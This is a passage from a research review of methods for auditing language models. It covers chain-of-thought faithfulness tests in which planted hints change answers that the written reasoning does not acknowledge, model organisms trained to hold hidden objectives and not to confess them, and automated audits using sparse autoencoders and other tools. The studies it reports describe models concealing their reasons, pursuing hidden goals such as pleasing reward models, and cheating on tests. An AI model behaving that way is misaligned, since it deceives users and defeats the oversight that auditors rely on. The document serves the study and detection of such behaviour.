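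The ratings also depend on which model is the judge. On overall interpretability, GPT-5.4's ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with Claude Opus 4.7's but only 0.18 with Mistral Small 4's, and the correlation between Claude's and Mistral's was about zero. The researchers also averaged over the four roles when comparing the judge with people, so they did not test whether a model playing a manager gives ratings like a real manager's.

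Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues propose using the judge for large-scale screening, followed by human evaluation. However, a judge that perfectly reproduced people's ratings would also reproduce the ratings' weaknesses. In the chess experiment, for example, such a judge would not have separated the useful explanations from the placebos.

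## Language models with planted hints and hidden objectives

Many language models now supply their own explanations, such as the chain of thought, the steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers. A reader can judge whether these steps are plausible, but can't look up the model's real reasons to compare them. Researchers therefore plant a cause themselves, much as they did with the huskies and wolves, and check whether the explanation mentions it.

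### A hint in the question

Suppose researchers ask a model which organ makes most of an adult's erythropoietin, a hormone that increases the production of red blood cells. The options are the liver, the bone marrow, the kidneys and the spleen. The model correctly answers "the kidneys". The researchers ask again, but add that a Stanford professor believes the answer is the liver. The model now answers "the liver", reasoning that the liver makes many of the proteins in the blood and produces this hormone before birth.

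The written reasoning leaves out something that changed the answer, since the model chose the kidneys until the prompt mentioned the professor. A reader might well accept the argument anyway, because both facts in it are true.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this kind of test on 12 reasoning models, with 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint that all pointed to a wrong answer. The steps were:

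1. Ask the question without a hint.
2. Ask it again with the hint.
3. Keep the case only if the model has switched to the answer in the hint.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If a hint changes the answers to 40 questions and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of them, the score is 25%.

The third step is less reliable than it looks because models sometimes change an answer for no clear reason, and with only four options the new answer may match the hint by chance. In such cases the hint didn't influence the answer, but leaving it out of the reasoning still lowers the score.

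Young's results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. One type of hint, which had no text and only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, produced 186 switches, in about 3% of runs. Another, which claimed that the model had given the wrong answer in an earlier conversation, produced 650 switches, in about 11% of runs. If 3% of answers switch by chance whatever the hint, more than a quarter of the 650 switches were accidental, and the score for that hint should be about 50% instead of the published 35.5%.

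*CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to reason more faithfully, uses a stricter test. It keeps only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the suggested wrong answer by chance.

### How often the reasoning mentions the hint

Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a widely cited version of the test in 2025 as *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so the models weren't leaving out the hints for brevity.

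The rates in Young's 2026 study are mostly much higher. They range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with an overall rate of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, scored 74.8% in the second, so the higher rates don't show that newer models are more open about their reasons. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the first study, and the new definition of acknowledgement was broader.

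The choice of judge also changes the rates. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure counted any telltale phrase, such as a reference to what a professor believes, as an acknowledgement. Three other language models judged the cases without such a phrase.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and three judges |
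|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The difference is probably large for the professor because a model can mention the professor and then give other reasons for its answer. The ranking of the models also changes, with Qwen3.5-27B seventh of the 12 according to Claude and first according to the other procedure.

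The result also depends on whether the judge reads the reasoning trace or the final answer. A simple keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Final answers may omit the hint simply because they are too short to include reasons, so the evidence does not establish Young's suggestion that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. Whatever the reason for the omission, a user who sees only the final answer will not learn about the hint.

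Training can make omissions more common. In an experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model practised arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model follow wrong hints more and more often, but it seldom mentioned them in its reasoning. Each of four changes to the training made the model mention the hints much more often.

### Why a mention proves less than an omission

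If the hint changed the answer, reasoning that omits it is incomplete. Researchers can conclude this by comparing two runs of the model, without a theory of how it works. The comparison doesn't establish that the model meant to hide the hint, or that the reasons it gave had no effect on its answer. The facts about the liver, for example, may have made it easier for the model to accept the professor's answer.

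The model would pass the test if it wrote that the professor favours the liver and that the liver makes many blood proteins. But it may have chosen the liver because of the professor and added the proteins afterwards, in which case half of its explanation is false. The test would miss this because it checks only for the cause that the researchers planted.

A model may also acknowledge some causes of its answers and not others. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Training a model to do well on hint tests may not make it more faithful in general. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 points on a hint test but only 2 on a more general set of questions.

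Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificial hints, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports on unmodified standard benchmarks. One sign is that a model argues for the same answer to two contradictory questions, such as "yes" both to whether one river is longer than another and to whether it is shorter.

Young also describes the argument that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring as long as dangerous behaviour usually leaves some sign in it, even if the reasoning doesn't reflect everything the model computes. Tests that use harmless hints, such as an answer attributed to a professor, are weak evidence about whether dangerous behaviour leaves such signs.

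### Four teams look for a hidden objective

Unlike a planted hint, which affects one answer, a hidden objective can affect a model's behaviour in many conversations. To find out whether auditors could detect a concealed objective, researchers train models to have one. They call these models "model organisms", by analogy with the animals that biologists study.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden objective in a language model. The model tried to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and they trained it not to reveal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse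 autoencoders were one of several techniques used in this audit.

A sparse autoencoder helps people read a model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation x from a large dictionary of patterns:

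x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each pattern d is a feature, and f is how strongly it is active. "Sparse" means nearly all the f values are zero for any given word, so an auditor has only a few features to look at. Researchers usually label a feature by giving a language model passages in which the feature is active and asking it what the passages have in common. The label might be "criticism of government regulation".

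A list of these labels is an explanation of the model's activity. Unlike the heat maps of foxes, the labels are meant to show people what to look for, but they are only guesses about what the passages share.

The game showed that people can find a concealed objective, but it couldn't show how much the autoencoders contributed, because the teams also had other techniques. The game is also hard to repeat because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, people can't search for an objective again once they know what it is.

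### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it many more models to audit. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on impossible programming problems. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B using either conversations that displayed it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

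The auditor could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any of them was right. This scoring is lenient, since a company that had to act on a single diagnosis would probably be right less often.

| Auditor's tools | Found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
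| Chat and automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries of test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are text completion, user sampling and prefilling, none of which looks inside the model. In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. The automated versions use a second language model to write many different prompts. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, these tools were no better than chat.

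Honesty steering changes a model's activations to make its answers more honest. It often made models report faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating those faults.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in some cases. For example, one model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. When it also had the autoencoder, whose labels mentioned AI governance and regulation, the auditor asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15.

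Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that performed well in isolation often failed to help the auditor, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. For the model that cheated at programming, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Despite this clue, the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

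The gap had other causes. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the auditor never used it. Auditors who read summaries of test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as auditors who had no summaries. A developer who had scored only the tools' output would have missed these problems.

Like other language models used in place of people, Claude Haiku 4.5 may use explanations differently from human auditors. It was also one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as auditing models improve. Their results are stronger evidence about automated audits than about what a skilled human team could do.

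### What an auditor could learn by asking

An audit also needs a fair comparison group, because an internal tool may otherwise get credit for revealing an objective that the model would have stated if asked in the right way. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by deciding in advance what the models would say about themselves.

Researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a known rule that used one to four of the facts. A third of the models learned to give the true reason for each decision, a third learned to give a false one, and the rest learned to give no reason. A language model acting as auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with extra information, and then predicted that model's other decisions. This task is called forward simulation, and a random guess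 is right about half the time.

| What the auditor saw | Model gives no reasons | Model gives true reasons | Model gives false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Decisions and gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Decisions and a refined gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

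When the models gave true reasons, asking for them worked at least as well as using any internal tool. When they gave false reasons or none, gradients helped by about three to five points, but sparse autoencoders didn't.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to what each tool measures. An autoencoder feature for "red" may be active whenever the car is red, even if the model ignores colour, whereas the gradient for colour should then be small. When the researchers compared facts a model's rule used with facts it didn't, gradient scores ranked the relevant fact first at least 79% of the time. Autoencoder scores did so about half the time, no better than chance.

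### The toxicity audit

Guo and colleagues used the decision-theoretic method from their reanalysis of the hotel and beer reviews to ask how much an auditor could gain from sparse autoencoders. They trained one model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test comment, they picked one of the models at random and had it continue the text. The auditor saw the comment and the continuation, and judged whether the model was toxic. In some conditions, the auditor also saw the labels of the one to five most important features.

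The auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B. These are the gains in its accuracy over seeing only the comment and continuation, where 0.01 is one percentage point:

| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

Much larger gains were possible. An ideal reasoner who saw only the top three features could obtain about 96% of the theoretic value, which is the most anyone could gain from the case information. The fourth and fifth features added almost nothing to that figure, yet the simulated auditor kept improving when it saw them. Guo and colleagues conclude that the auditor had failed to extract information it already had, and suggest training auditors to use the features better.

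This failure differs from the one in *Pando*, where the features contained almost no information about the rule. Here they contained plenty, but the auditor, Qwen3-14B, couldn't use it, probably because it didn't know how often each combination of features goes with each model. An ideal reasoner knows this, but Qwen3-14B's instructions included no solved examples to learn it from. Showing the auditor twenty past cases with the right answers might close more of the gap than showing it more features.

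The small gains are also uncertain because the two sets of instructions were worded differently. Only the instructions with features told Qwen3-14B that it was a model security analyst, so some of the four-point gain could come from that wording, which the intervals don't account for. A placebo condition with the same instructions but random labels, like the random heat maps for the hotel reviews, would have separated the effect of the wording from that of the features. Qwen3-14B also wrote the feature labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would understand them.

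### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

All these audits use models that were deliberately trained to have a particular behaviour, usually through brief training on a narrow subject. If this training leaves traces that a naturally arising objective would not, the audits make the tools look better than they are. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model trained to keep a word secret. Auditors could often find the word by looking for concepts that were active inside the model but absent from the conversation.

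Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects how easily a model's quirks can be detected. They used seven methods to give each small model one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the methods so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often, then tried to detect the quirks with tools that included activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

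The results varied widely between training methods, and the methods ranked differently from one quirk to the next. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into the model's original training data, which is probably closer to how an unwanted behaviour would arise. On average, quirks were also harder to find when a fresh model had learned them from another model's answers. The activation oracles identified only 16.3% of the quirks in these models, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained ones. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

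A planted behaviour can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour often damages a model's general abilities. Some models repeated themselves in ordinary conversation. The researchers also examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into likely words. The lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

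They suggest repairing the damage by blending the trained model with the original:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ stands for the original weights and W₁ for the weights after training. If q is 1, the model keeps the full planted behaviour and all the damage, and if q is 0, it is the original model. A researcher can look for a value in between that keeps the behaviour and most of the model's abilities.

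Zhong and colleagues defend planted rules as a favourable test, arguing that a tool that fails on a small model with a simple rule is unlikely to succeed on a real one. The argument is reasonable if planting makes the auditor's job easier. But Wang and colleagues found that the *Pando* models they examined had lost some of their conversational ability, so a tool's failure could partly reflect that damage. They report the link between damage and detection for the logit lens, however, and it may not apply to sparse autoencoders.

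Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models whose behaviour wasn't planted. Since nobody knows which training method produces models most like future ones, they recommend testing tools on many kinds of planted model. This protects against choosing a tool that works on only one kind, but it can't show that any of them resembles a model that developed an objective on its own.

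### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues looked for odd behaviour that models already had. They ran the models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly real user requests, and had a language model pick out surprising answers, then edit the prompts to find what caused them.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range of possible results in 26 of 30 responses. When "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The names had evidently misled the model, so researchers can check explanations of the error against a known cause without having to plant one.

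The researchers tested a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, and a tool that describes activations in ordinary prose. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Sometimes Claude could also use one of the tools. None of them improved its predictions for either of the two models it examined, and they didn't improve predictions by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

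The tools usually detected both the prompt feature and the behaviour it caused, but not the connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the prose descriptions stated the connection in only 0.6% of cases. When a model has a planted secret, finding a strange concept active inside it is already a clue. But finding "maximum" active is unsurprising in an ordinary conversation about code, and the auditor still has to work out whether it caused the mistake.

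These behaviours are natural, but they aren't hidden objectives. Claude could read their causes in the prompt without a tool, so a tool had less to add. The result is good evidence that success with planted objectives doesn't carry over to everyday mistakes, but weaker evidence about objectives that a model acquires in training and conceals.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their test is a proxy, since anyone who can edit the prompt can try the edit and see the result. They argue that developers most need internal tools for questions nobody can check, such as whether a model privately suspected it was being tested. But researchers can measure a tool's reliability only on questions with known answers, and Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on those as a bad sign for the ones that can't be checked.

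Others defend the tools as a source of ideas for auditors to check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an internal tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained translated prompts with untranslated answers. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to settle whether the tools help auditors find ideas, but future studies could include a comparison group of auditors who have the same description and the same number of guesses, but no tool.
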